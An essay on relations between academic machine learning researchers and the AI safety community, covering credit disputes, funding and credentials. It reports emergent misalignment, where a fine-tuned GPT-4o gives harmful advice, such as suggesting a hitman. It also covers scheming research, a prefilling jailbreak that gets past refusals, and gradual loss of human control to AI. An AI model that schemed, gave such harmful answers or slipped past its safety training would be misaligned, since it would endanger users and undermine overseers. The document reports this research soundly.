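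Applying for a PhD is a much smaller commitment than doing one. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written in late 2024 for people coming out of programmes like MATS, estimates that applications take between a few days and a few weeks of work and cost around $80 each. American deadlines mostly fall in December for a start the following autumn, so applicants have months to look for jobs before they have to decide. Students can also leave partway through, though the author warns that this may upset an adviser and make life harder for the next safety student who applies. A commenter added that studying in the United States is one of the easiest ways for people from abroad to get long-term permission to work there.

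## How does each community judge the other's researchers?

Researchers seldom look closely into someone from the other community, so they judge from a few posts or papers, a CV, and what their own colleagues think. In the interview *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination* (2023), Krueger, who belongs to both communities, said that people who worry about AI destroying humanity don't understand or appreciate how machine learning researchers see things, and vice versa. He thinks this matters because he doubts that technical research alone can ever make very advanced AI safe enough. If it can't, people would have to agree not to build or release some systems, which would take the support of many academics who aren't yet convinced.

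### What academics say about safety researchers

Krueger recalls that most academics thought the field "very fringe" until quite recently, but nobody surveyed academics at the time about their opinion of safety researchers. LessWrong has hosted claims that AI systems will be "rational agents", which pursue goals consistently, and that they might base decisions on what other, imagined AIs would do. Krueger, quoted in Transformer, says such claims lead some established academics to place the forum's writers at the peak of "mount stupid", a phrase from popular accounts of the Dunning–Kruger effect that describes someone who knows very little and feels very sure.

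These academics are judging a whole forum by its strangest claims. That is understandable if they have no time to read more, but it would lead them to dismiss Neel Nanda's work on grokking, which appeared there before ICLR accepted it as a spotlight.

Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, told Transformer about a different feeling, which she compared to the suspicion people have of someone "who's trying to recruit you to their religion". People can feel that suspicion even toward a competent recruiter. It is also a reaction to how the community grows, through student groups, fellowships and career advice that present the work as a moral cause. Saphra added that safety is now a "super hot topic" in computer science departments, where plenty of students want to work on it.

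Some academics object to how closely safety researchers are connected. A group of researchers quoted in the publication Transformer compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts about 50 years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers badly wanted to see language and over-interpreted what the animals did. The group noted that a small, overlapping set of authors from one tight-knit community had written most of the scheming papers, and that people worried about rogue AI may be too quick to see it. The group takes the risk seriously and wants stricter experiments. Its criticism is a good reason for outsiders to repeat the scheming studies, but it doesn't show that any particular result is wrong.

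### Newcomers and established researchers in interpretability

The best-documented quarrel concerns people who study the inner workings of language models. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two groups of them. The older group belongs to natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI research that deals with language. Its members were publishing such analyses by 2016 and had their own workshop from 2018.

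The newer group calls its work mechanistic interpretability. Chris Olah coined the term in 2020, when he was studying networks that recognise images. He wanted to distinguish his approach from most interpretability research on images, which consisted of highlighting the pixels that had most influenced a network's answer. Many researchers had begun to distrust that method. Olah's approach was new for images, but in 2021 the group moved on to language models, where NLP researchers had been pursuing much the same goals for years.

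Many of the newcomers had no background in NLP, or even in machine learning, and came because they thought they could make AI models less dangerous by understanding them. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and private chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Many NLP researchers didn't know that the new group existed, and Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that the newcomers may have taken their absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

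The two groups clashed when the newcomers began to publish at conferences. Yonatan Belinkov, a professor at the Technion in Israel, complained on social media that one paper failed to engage with a large body of work from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". (Probing means training a small model to read information out of a larger one's internal states.)

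In one example, Nanda's popular 2022 guide to the field credited a technique called activation patching to a paper from that year. In this technique, researchers copy internal values from one run of a network into another to see which part of the network causes a given answer. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two papers from 2020. They also point out that Nanda counted the technique, but not the paper he credited with it, as mechanistic interpretability. Nanda had avoided a strict definition of the field, and wrote that it "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste. Andreas thought the main difference between mechanistic interpretability and the other kind of interpretability was the authors' social network.

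Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that in one common use the word "mechanistic" identifies a paper's authors rather than its methods. They are not neutral, since their own work is closer to the older group's. They also sorted papers by how the lead authors had entered the field, so the two groups were bound to look socially distinct. But their evidence of earlier work doesn't depend on that sorting. For each of the main methods, they cite NLP papers that predate the newcomers' versions, and readers can check the dates.

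They also credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular, and admit that NLP researchers have benefited. Donors close to effective altruism have put millions into mechanistic interpretability, and many students want to study it, so NLP researchers increasingly use the label for their own work.

### What safety researchers say about academics

The safety community's most common complaint about academics is that they are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton said that someone who expects AI to take off within two years might feel that "we can't be standing around writing." Krueger's *Publish or perish* (2023), a LessWrong post, urges safety researchers to write for academic readers. In the comments, a neuroscientist who had started publishing on the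 forum called peer review an "insane slowdown" in the exchange of ideas.

Peer review is slow, but researchers who use it can still share their work quickly by posting preprints before a conference makes its decision.

Another commenter, who works on both neuroscience and alignment, was harsher. He said that academics oversell results, chase fashionable subjects and split their findings into too many papers, and that they say so themselves. He sometimes reads a paper closely and writes to its author, who tells him he may be the first person to read it that closely apart from collaborators and referees.

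Others in the safety community think its members are unfair to academics. One commenter under *Publish or perish* wrote that Yudkowsky's "grudge against academia" had set back alignment research, including work unconnected to his own institute, because his influence had made the attitude a norm. A reader of another LessWrong discussion, who wanted more professors to supervise safety students, also thought that a few members resented universities. These are two people's impressions, and Yudkowsky's influence is hard to separate from the other reasons safety researchers give for not writing papers, such as lack of time.

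A grudge against academics would matter most among grantmakers. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley machine learning professor who also works on safety, said in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had failed to fund some academics he considered obvious choices, and he attributed this to a bias against academia. An Open Philanthropy staff member replied that they hadn't turned down anyone Steinhardt strongly recommended. Steinhardt had sent a list of names in late 2022, when the staff member was busy with emergency applications from people who had lost their grants in the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, and the staff member had been slow to contact the people on it. The staff member expected to agree with much of the list. The delay looks more like the result of a staff shortage than of a low opinion of professors.

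### The argument over Redwood Research

The exchange between Steinhardt and Open Philanthropy took place in the comments under a post attacking Redwood Research, a safety non-profit in Berkeley. Two safety researchers published the post in March 2023 as the first part of the series *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. They described themselves as one senior researcher, with more than four years' experience, and one junior, and withheld their names because they thought giving them would be "professionally unwise". Their caution is understandable in a field where people get jobs through references, especially as a chief executive of Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder, sat on Redwood's board. But they criticised Redwood for its lack of credentials, and readers could not check theirs.

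The critics first objected that Redwood had too few senior machine learning researchers. It had received about $21 million since 2021, about $14 million of it for its own work and the rest for running a shared office. It hired almost entirely from the effective altruism community. Its most experienced machine learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, which the critics considered equivalent to having just finished a PhD. Its chief executive, Nate Thomas, had a doctorate in physics. Its chief technology officer, Buck Shlegeris, had worked as a software engineer and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and had little background in machine learning research. The critics struggled to think of any organisation that had produced substantial results without senior people who knew the subject.

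The critics cited a Redwood project as an example of the harm they thought this had done. Redwood had tried to build a language model that would never write a passage in which someone gets hurt, by repeatedly finding inputs that made it fail and training it on them. Redwood's staff admitted that they fell well short and the model still failed on randomly chosen inputs. The critics called this "wholly unsurprising". Hundreds or thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to make image classifiers resist deliberate attacks, and the best one still got more than half its answers wrong on a standard test when the attacker made barely visible changes to the images. The critics thought Redwood could have saved a lot of time and money by reading this work and talking to the researchers who did it.

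Nanda disagreed about the doctorates. He thought many demands for a PhD in machine learning were "gatekeeping nonsense" and that a PhD was only an OK proxy for skill. He said many students have poor supervisors and learn little about building large systems. He would have notably more respect for the skills of someone who had gone straight from a first degree to four years at a leading AI company. In interpretability, he thought ordinary machine learning experience wasn't much help and could even teach bad research taste, meaning a habit of working on unhelpful problems. An engineer with a doctorate, who had interviewed many job applicants, broadly agreed. He expected someone with a new PhD to be good at searching the literature, but thought they might only have written throwaway code to produce the figures for a paper.

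The critics had called a PhD the minimum for research scientists at most major laboratories, but acknowledged that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic had no doctorate in machine learning. Nanda agreed that Redwood should put more effort into hiring people with machine learning experience, though he felt this much more strongly about the project to prevent harmful text than about interpretability. Both sides thought Redwood needed people who knew the earlier research, but they disagreed about whether a degree was a good way to find them.

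Nanda's exception for interpretability is the weaker part of his argument, because experience would have been useful there too. Saphra and Wiegreffe found several years of relevant NLP research that newcomers had missed. But he was right that training can teach bad habits. Someone who learned interpretability from mainstream work on images before 2020 would mostly have learned the pixel-highlighting method, which many researchers were coming to distrust.

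Steinhardt, whom the critics had mentioned as an adviser to Redwood, defended it. He argued that anyone can make the failure of an ambitious project look obvious afterwards, and said people had told him beforehand that several of his own most successful projects wouldn't work. He also judged Shlegeris to be a stronger researcher than most people with machine learning doctorates, weaker at experiments but very strong on concepts. Some of the critics, who had judged Shlegeris by his CV, then raised their opinion of him on the word of a professor who had worked with him, much as the hiring managers in John Teichman's interviews would have done. Steinhardt's connection with Redwood makes him less impartial, but it is also how he knew the work.

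The critics' evidence about quality doesn't fit well with their complaint about seniority. They thought Redwood's best interpretability paper was no more impressive than two papers from outside Redwood, one mainly by two independent researchers and the other by two PhD students. One of these was Nanda's paper on grokking, and he pointed out that Steinhardt joined only after the main research was finished, to help write it up. If junior people working almost alone could match Redwood's best work, a shortage of senior staff can't be the whole explanation for its modest output. Thomas accepted that the output was too low, and blamed this in substantial part on how he and his colleagues had organised and managed the team.

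Other commenters argued about whether the failed project had been original. Dan Hendrycks pointed out that researchers at Meta and elsewhere had begun similar projects before Redwood, training models on examples that people had deliberately found to break them. A Redwood researcher replied that he could fool Meta's model by hand in about ten minutes, but needed specially built tools to fool Redwood's. Hendrycks then guessed that about 100 papers had used the approach before Redwood, but he still thought that researchers had explored it too little at the time, and he agreed that the project did not simply duplicate earlier work. Readers could learn more about what Redwood had achieved from this exchange, between people who knew the details, than from the argument about degrees.

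### Does it matter who wrote the argument?

If academics judge safety writing partly by its author, the same argument should do better with a professor's name on it. *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), a small study by Vael Gates and Collin Burns, bears on this. They picked authors at random from the 2021 NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences, and about 28 of them read or watched the same eight introductions to AI safety. They rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it, and how informative it was. The table ranks the introductions overall and gives each author's position or background around that time.

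| Place | Author | Background | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt | Machine learning professor | How larger AI systems come to behave differently |
| 2 | Vael Gates | Not an AI researcher | What about 100 AI researchers think of the arguments |
| 3 | Sam Bowman | NLP professor | Why NLP researchers should engage with safety |
| 4 | John Schulman | Machine learning researcher at OpenAI | Common misconceptions about alignment |
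| 5 | Stuart Russell | AI professor | A short overview of the problem |
| 6 | Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher, formerly at OpenAI | Research directions in alignment |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra | Researcher at a charitable funder | How modern AI could become misaligned |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith | Philosopher | Existential risk from AI that seeks power |

Gates and Burns think highly of the bottom three and, in their experience, effective altruists tend to like them too. Participants often wrote in comments that they wanted to see empirical evidence and hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on existential risk.

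Four of the top five pieces are by AI researchers and the bottom two are not, but this is weak evidence that an author's background mattered. If it made no difference, the three authors who weren't AI researchers would still rank this low overall about one time in five. Christiano had led a team at OpenAI and still finished behind Gates. The rankings are also uncertain. When participants rated how much they liked each piece, Steinhardt averaged 5.7 and Gates 5.4, and a reader of the study calculated that chance alone would produce a gap that big 29 per cent of the time. The reader's test treated the two sets of ratings as coming from different people, but the same people rated both pieces, so comparing each participant's two scores would have been a better test.

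The subject matter of the readings explains participants' preferences at least as well as who wrote them. Several readers noticed that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, while Cotra and Carlsmith argue for the danger directly. Participants may have preferred Steinhardt because he said little that they would dispute. They also went through the readings in a fixed order, with Carlsmith's talk straight after Steinhardt's posts.

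The participants in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* could see who had written the materials. One reader of the study suspected that most of their written comments were really about status, because the same idea can seem deep from someone they respect and "speculative" from a stranger. He suggested repeating the study with the names swapped, so that a well-known machine learning researcher appeared to have written Cotra's essay. Gates replied that they probably didn't have the time, money or access to enough researchers to do this, but thought the importance of status was "pretty true", given the results and a lot of anecdotal evidence.

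Gates's own talk is the main exception, perhaps because it presents the views of other machine learning researchers, so the audience was in a sense hearing from colleagues. The participants also knew that Gates was running the survey and hadn't yet paid them. This may have made them kinder, though Gates doubted it because they were quite willing to criticise.

Since then, nobody seems to have run the study with the names swapped or asked a proper sample of either community what it thinks of the other's researchers. The most recent testimony comes from a handful of interviews in Transformer's late 2025 article.

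### Training, work and circle

Someone who dismisses a safety researcher may mean that the person lacks training, does weak work, or belongs to the wrong circle, and people often say one when they mean another. Imagining the paper without its author's name helps separate these criticisms. Belinkov's complaint that a paper ignored five years of research would still stand, because any specialist could check the references. Saphra's comparison with religious recruiters would have no one to apply to. A complaint about training would be unnecessary, because training is a way to guess at the quality of someone's work, and the reader could judge the work directly.

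The evidence for the complaint about training is poor, because independent researchers and PhD students wrote the papers that Redwood's critics held up as models. Nanda's opposing claim that a PhD can teach bad taste is one experienced researcher's opinion. Redwood's critics may have seen the weakness of arguing from degrees. Writing as Anonymous Omega about Conjecture, another safety organisation, they attributed part of their scepticism to its staff's limited research track record, which is closer to a judgement of the work.

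The complaint about weak work is better supported when it means that safety researchers sometimes repeat earlier work. Saphra and Wiegreffe show this for interpretability, and people in the safety community say it too. A commenter under *Publish or perish*, who writes for both journals and forums, said reviewers would quickly demolish some forum research for duplicating studies its authors had never heard of. Repeated work can still be correct, though, and it can improve on the original, as Redwood's model may have done. Nobody has measured how often safety researchers repeat earlier work, or whether they do so more than academics in neighbouring fields.

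Safety researchers make a similar complaint about academics, that their work is irrelevant. Nanda thought most academic interpretability research wasn't very good at explaining large language models or useful for his own work. He called this a biased opinion and named three university laboratories as exceptions, which suggests he had read the work and wasn't simply dismissing academics.

Both communities form circles. Researchers who noticed that earlier work was being reinvented under the name of mechanistic interpretability were often also asking the newcomers to attend NLP conferences and read NLP papers. NLP researchers had been overlooked themselves. At ICML in 2020, more than three times as many papers cited the leading computer vision conference as cited any of the main NLP conferences, according to an analysis that Saphra and Wiegreffe mention. But a researcher's circle is better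 evidence of which papers they have read than of how well they think.

Popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability often start their account of language models in 2021 or 2022. A physicist with a doctorate who relied on these tutorials would miss the earlier research, as would a student without one, and either could catch up by reading older work.

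## Does standing earned in one community count in the other?

Anyone can catch up on the other community's papers, but getting credit there depends on other people's judgement. Getting credit is easiest for someone whose paper both communities want to read, as happened in 2025 with a paper on a strange side effect of training.

### One result, from preprint to *Nature*

A small group of researchers fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer in the training data contained a security flaw, with no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It told a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman. On a chosen set of questions, it gave harmful answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. Models trained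 on secure code stayed well behaved, as did models trained on the same insecure code when the user gave a good reason for wanting it, such as a class.

Betley, Tan and colleagues announced *Emergent Misalignment* on the Alignment Forum by posting the finished paper's abstract and introduction. Willison (2025), a programmer with a popular blog, had quoted the abstract by 25 February 2025. ICML had closed its submissions at the end of January, so the group had almost certainly written the paper for academic reviewers before anyone on the forum saw it.

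| Date | Step | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Preprint and forum post | Readers, and other teams who tested the result |
| July 2025 | Publication at ICML | Peer review and a conference paper |
| January 2026 | Publication in *Nature* | New experiments, a second peer review and press attention |

*Emergent Misalignment* had authors with mixed backgrounds. Jan Betley and Owain Evans worked at Truthful AI, a non-profit in Berkeley. Evans, who has a doctorate in philosophy, supervised the project. Anna Sztyber-Betley was at Warsaw University of Technology, and others were at University College London, the University of Toronto and the UK's AI Security Institute. *Nature* lists Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast about AI, as unaffiliated. Daniel Tan worked on the paper as a MATS fellow, and MATS displays it among its research. Open Philanthropy funded Betley and Evans.

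They sent a longer paper to *Nature* on 18 April 2025. The journal accepted it seven months later and published it online on 14 January 2026. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) reported three new sets of experiments. The team produced the same effect with sequences of numbers such as 666 and 911, written by a model instructed to be evil. They tracked a model through training and found no simple stopping point that would keep the coding skill and avoid the misalignment. They also found the effect in a model not yet trained to act as an assistant, which ruled out a popular explanation. *Nature* published the reviewers' reports, so readers can check which experiments the reviewers prompted.

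Other teams did much of the most useful checking, working from the preprint. Edward Turner and colleagues, including Neel Nanda, got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time by fine-tuning models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. Researchers at OpenAI found the effect in one of the company's reasoning models and traced it partly to an internal feature they called a "toxic persona". Both teams had posted their results by June 2025, before ICML met. In this case, quick, informal publication led to the independent testing that Navaie found missing from all ten papers in the pilot sample.

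Betley, Tan and Niels Warncke shared first authorship on the preprint and the forum post. In *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and Sztyber-Betley shared it, and Tan was listed fourth. The *Nature* paper's contribution statement credits Betley and Sztyber-Betley with the initial finding. Someone who looked only at the author lists would give Tan much more credit for the preprint than for the *Nature* paper, although the second grew out of the first.

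Publication in *Nature* probably added little to the authors' standing among safety researchers, many of whom had read the preprint almost eleven months earlier, but it did more for their standing outside that community. Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a press notice in Japanese, directs readers to a commentary that the journal published with the paper. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* includes a reaction from Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist in Madrid. Transformer cites a Pew survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists would act in the public's interest. Safety researchers can draw on some of that trust by publishing in a journal that the public has heard of, but hardly any of it by posting on a forum.

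### Safety papers that won prizes

One of the three papers that ICLR (2025) named as outstanding was about safety. In *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a model's answer. The model learns to open with a refusal, so an attacker who gets past the opening, for instance by supplying the first words of a helpful reply, can often get the harmful answer. According to finisky, in *ICLR 2025 Outstanding Paper*, the work came from Princeton and Google DeepMind. Its authors include two Princeton professors, Prateek Mittal and Peter Henderson. The award is therefore good evidence that academics respect safety as a subject, but weak evidence that they respect standing gained on forums.

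An ICML best-paper award from 2024 is better evidence, because several of the winners came from the safety community. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues, whose affiliations included University College London, Anthropic and MATS, had two AI models argue for different answers to a question before a judge who knew less than they did. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without any help. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed debate as a safety method in a 2018 preprint, when all three worked at OpenAI, but the prize went to the people who tested the idea six years later. ICML's 2026 honourable mention for Adam Gleave and his co-authors also went to an experimental paper.

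### What holds forum writers back

A forum post seldom counts in a tenure file because no editor accepted it and there is no acceptance rate for deans to check. A referee can praise it in a letter, but the candidate usually can't list it among the publications the committee counts. Even sympathetic academics put forum writing in a separate category. Navaie finds Alex Flint's 2021 essay *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* compelling but discusses it as "grey literature", meaning work published outside journals and conferences.

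Forum posts also drop out of the citation record. The *Nature* paper has 42 references, including 17 preprints but no forum posts. One reference is a NeurIPS paper by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who found that a single direction in a model's internal activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. They had first described this finding on LessWrong. A reader who follows the citations will find the conference paper but may never learn about the earlier post.

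Preprints are the obvious halfway stage, but arXiv, where machine learning researchers post most of theirs, has become harder for newcomers to use. Jones (2026), a science journalist, reports that an email address from a reputable institution used to be enough for a first submission. Since 21 January 2026, a first-time author has also needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. Authors who have already posted in that section of arXiv are exempt. The change is meant to stop a large number of fraudulent submissions, many of them written with AI.

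Endorsers must have posted a certain number of papers in the field between three months and five years ago. Daniel could probably get an endorsement in an afternoon, because his colleagues at the laboratory publish on arXiv. Marta doesn't need one. The rule is hardest on people who know nobody in either community, because they have to persuade a stranger. Monperrus, a professor of software engineering in Stockholm, has published his conditions for endorsing people he doesn't know. He wants the full draft, which he skims and then runs through an AI review.

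arXiv's endorsement system now resembles membership of the Alignment Forum, since someone inside has to vouch for the newcomer. The bar is much lower on arXiv, though, because an endorser only has to judge that a paper suits the subject and that its author knows the basics, and doesn't need to check whether the paper is correct.

According to *Attention Authors* (2025), an arXiv notice dated 31 October, arXiv's computer science section takes review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review. A position paper argues for a view, as many of the best-known alignment posts do. The rule would also have applied to the summary of 70 interpretability papers whose author complained about the Alignment Forum in 2021. Conceptual writers therefore have to wait for peer review before posting to arXiv, or stay on the forum, whereas experimenters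 can post a preprint at once and let colleagues use it during review.

### Professors in the safety community

Laboratories have hired some professors straight into senior safety posts. Google DeepMind hired Anca Dragan of Berkeley to lead its work on AI safety and alignment. Anthropic hired Sam Bowman of New York University, whose introduction to safety came third in Gates and Burns's study, and he went on to lead alignment research there. Neither had to build up karma first, but both had already shown an interest in safety. Marta, who has no safety papers, couldn't count on being hired the same way.

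Mentoring fellows would be a good way for her to enter the AI safety community. Fellowships need people who can supervise, which professors do for a living, and hiring managers told John Teichman that this skill was the scarcest. After a few months, other mentors would also know how she judges people, which they couldn't learn from a dozen NeurIPS papers, and they could start to treat her recommendations as calibrated references. At present, her recommendations would probably carry less weight with MATS mentors than letters from a safety organisation.

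On LessWrong, Marta would start with no karma and a newcomer's voting weight. Readers who knew her papers would still look at her first post whatever its score, so this is a fairly small obstacle. The bigger drawback is the time she would spend answering comments, which would not improve her standing at her university.

### Venues meant for both

The online journal *Distill* was an ambitious attempt to join the two systems. Chris Olah, Shan Carter and others launched it in March 2017 to publish peer-reviewed machine learning articles with interactive diagrams, which researchers could cite like any other paper. In 2020 it published *Zoom In*, in which Olah, who has no degree, and his colleagues set out the approach that became mechanistic interpretability.

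The volunteer editors of *Distill* paused the journal in July 2021 for a year, or possibly indefinitely, and it doesn't seem to have reopened. They wrote that running a journal caused a great deal of friction and had left the team struggling with burnout. They had also come to doubt that a journal was better than encouraging authors to publish on their own sites. Olah's team at Anthropic now publishes long interactive articles on its own website. These are widely read, but their authority comes from the team's reputation and Anthropic's name rather than from outside review.

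AI safety has gained several specialist venues since 2024. The Technical AI Safety Conference first met in Tokyo that year, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. A new journal, *SuperIntelligence – Robotics – Safety & Alignment*, included OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment, a way of training models to reason about safety rules before they answer, in its second volume in 2025. Betley and colleagues cite the journal version in *Nature*.

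OpenAI's paper may not help the journal's other authors much. It was already well known as a preprint, so it gave the journal more standing than the journal gave it. The journal is only two years old, so nobody has followed its authors long enough to know what publishing there indicates about a researcher. Young researchers who need jobs therefore have good reason to send their best work to ICML, which makes it harder for the journal to build a reputation.

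### A code for alignment research

In July 2026 Navaie, of Lancaster University, proposed a different way to connect the two communities. The Epistemic Code for AI Safety and Alignment sets rules for how authors support and document their claims, wherever they publish. Its eight principles cover openness, full reporting, claims in proportion to the evidence, independent verification, care of data and code, attempts to break the result, accounting for uncertainty, and what Navaie calls "epistemic hygiene" in one table and "decision relevance" in another. The requirements for authors would depend on how others might use the claim.

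| Kind of claim | Least the code would require |
|---|---|
| Early conceptual work | Label conjectures; keep a list of uncertainties; disclose conflicts of interest |
| Experiments that steer research | Register the study or its analysis in advance; report failures too; release what others need to repeat it |
| Claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophe or deception | Independent replication or testing by people trying to refute it; a report of those attempts; an uncertainty audit |
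| Claims that justify releasing a model or a policy | All eight principles, unless there is a documented reason to withhold dangerous material |

Authors who wanted to withhold something dangerous would need approval from a committee that includes an outside expert. Its members would sign a public record of the decision and set a date or condition for reconsidering it.

The emergent misalignment papers would probably do well under the second row. They come with public data and code, and they include several control experiments and results from models where the effect was weak. Advance registration fits them less well. The papers describe the original finding as surprising even to researchers in the field, and nobody can register a result they don't expect, though the researchers could have registered the follow-up experiments.

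Navaie tried the scoring scheme on eight influential papers, giving each principle 0, 1 or 2 points. A second person scored three of the papers and agreed on 83 per cent of the marks. All eight scored zero for full reporting and for uncertainty accounting. Navaie writes that independent verification also scored near zero in every group, but in the table the four papers on learning from human preferences average 0.75, and the single papers on interpretability and robustness score 1 each. Only the safety testing group, with two papers, averages zero. The case for more independent checking is still strong, but this audit supports it less than Navaie suggests.

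Navaie admits that the code is untested and that a laboratory adopting it alone would take on a burden its rivals did not. As remedies, Navaie proposes that conferences require the code, that funders set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims, and that regulators and public buyers ask for it. No conference or funder seems to have done so yet. If one did, a sceptical academic could assess Daniel's experiments without knowing anything about him. The code would help less with Daniel's essays, because its requirements are lightest for conceptual work.

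### Who crosses most easily

Established academics who already work on something close to safety move into the safety community most easily, because a lab can hire them directly into a senior job. Universities hardly ever hire safety researchers this way, because they almost always want a doctorate, and a position at Anthropic or a paper in *Nature* seldom makes up for the lack of one. Safety researchers who do become professors, such as David Krueger, have generally done a PhD.

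Credit for individual papers carries over more evenly between the two communities. A strong experimental paper can count in both with almost no extra work, and its named authors benefit most. A researcher whose main contribution was an argument in the comments, or an internal memo that sent the project in the right direction, gets no credit that a university can count.

Conceptual writers can also gain recognition in the other community, but they seem to need more help. Nora Ammann has written a LessWrong series on the philosophy of alignment research, which Navaie cites but says stops short of setting rules. She also co-wrote a paper arguing that people could gradually lose control of the economy, culture and government to AI without any sudden takeover. ICML accepted it in 2025 in its track for position papers, which had opened the year before. Her co-authors included two machine learning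 professors, Krueger and David Duvenaud of Toronto. The reviewers couldn't see the names, so these shouldn't have swayed the decision. But professors also know how to write for such reviewers, and safety researchers outside academia had told Krueger that they didn't.

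## How has the AI safety field used the names of senior academics?

Newspapers and governments don't review papers, so a professor's name matters more to them than skill at writing for reviewers. Since 2015, organisations in the AI safety field have asked eminent scientists to sign letters, appear first in lists of authors, chair a report and brief politicians. Less eminent people had been giving many of the same warnings for years.

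### How borrowed prestige works

Suppose Daniel, who had a forum account and no doctorate, had written to a newspaper in 2014 to say that advanced AI might escape human control. An editor could have looked him up and thrown the letter away without considering the argument. If a professor famous for other work had said the same thing, the editor could have dismissed her only by finding a mistake in the argument or explaining why her achievements didn't qualify her to judge this question. He might have looked foolish if he got it wrong, so it would have been easier to commission an article. Once the article appeared, other scientists who privately agreed would have taken less of a risk by saying so.

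The editor may do all this without thinking the claim any more likely to be true. Say he puts the value of looking into it at 2 and the effort at 5, so he ignores Daniel. If avoiding the embarrassment of having ignored a famous professor is worth 4 to him, looking into her version is worth 6, and he does it. The committee that reconsidered Lord Rayleigh's manuscript, however, changed its opinion of the work.

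The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, openly uses this kind of standing. Its *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* advises readers to take company insiders' predictions "with a grain of salt", because companies gain from hype. It cites two "Turing Award winners and deep learning pioneers", Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, and journalists often call the three men the "godfathers of AI".

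### Stuart Russell and the first letters

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor, was the AI safety field's most useful early supporter in computer science. He and Peter Norvig wrote the textbook that a large share of AI students use, so his colleagues could not easily dismiss him as uninformed. In May 2014 he and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, wrote an article for the *Independent* warning against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. The headline named only Hawking, who was the best known of the four but had never worked on AI.

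Tegmark had just co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which held a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and then published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The institute listed Russell first among the signatories and described him as co-author of the standard textbook. It listed presidents and past presidents of the main AI societies next. LeCun, Hinton, Bengio and the founders of DeepMind also signed.

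The letter was easy to sign because it called for research on making AI reliable and beneficial, and mentioned neither extinction nor a pause. Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey wrote an accompanying list of research questions, which included the control of superhuman machines as well as familiar topics such as proving that software does what its designers intended. An academic could support both documents for the sake of the familiar topics. LeCun, who signed the letter, has since become a leading critic of predictions that AI will destroy humanity. The press still made the letter sound alarming, as in CNET's headline, "Artificial intelligence experts sign open letter to protect mankind from machines".

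This support didn't make the field respectable immediately. In 2021 Dean and colleagues mentioned its "high-profile endorsements" from Russell and Nick Bostrom, but still called it a nascent research community. Bostrom only loosely counts as an endorser, because he had helped to found the field. Transformer also credits him and Russell with bringing alignment to the attention of mainstream researchers.

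### Two statements in 2023

The Future of Life Institute's next well-known letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published in March 2023, asked for much more. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute listed Bengio first, citing his Turing Award, and Russell second, again citing his textbook, both ahead of Elon Musk. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

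The organisers could choose the order of the names, but most journalists led with Musk. This was awkward because the organisers had written that decisions about advanced AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". The letter also cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", and the researchers who wrote that paper objected that the campaign was distracting people from harm that AI was already doing. Reuters headlined its story "AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research". Some early signatures were also false, including one in LeCun's name.

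Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* that a six-month pause was far too little. On 30 March a reporter at a White House briefing quoted his prediction that everyone on Earth would die, and people in the room laughed.

The Center for AI Safety, Dan Hendrycks's organisation, published its statement two months later. Its single sentence says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The list of signatories began with Hinton and then Bengio, followed by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Visitors to the website could filter the list to show only "AI Scientists" or only "Other Notable Figures". Hendrycks announced the statement on the forums as "Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics, and Many Other Notable Figures".

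Hinton became available only at the beginning of May, when he resigned from Google. He hadn't signed the March letter because he didn't want to criticise the company in public while he worked there. The *New York Times* headline about his departure called him "The Godfather of A.I."

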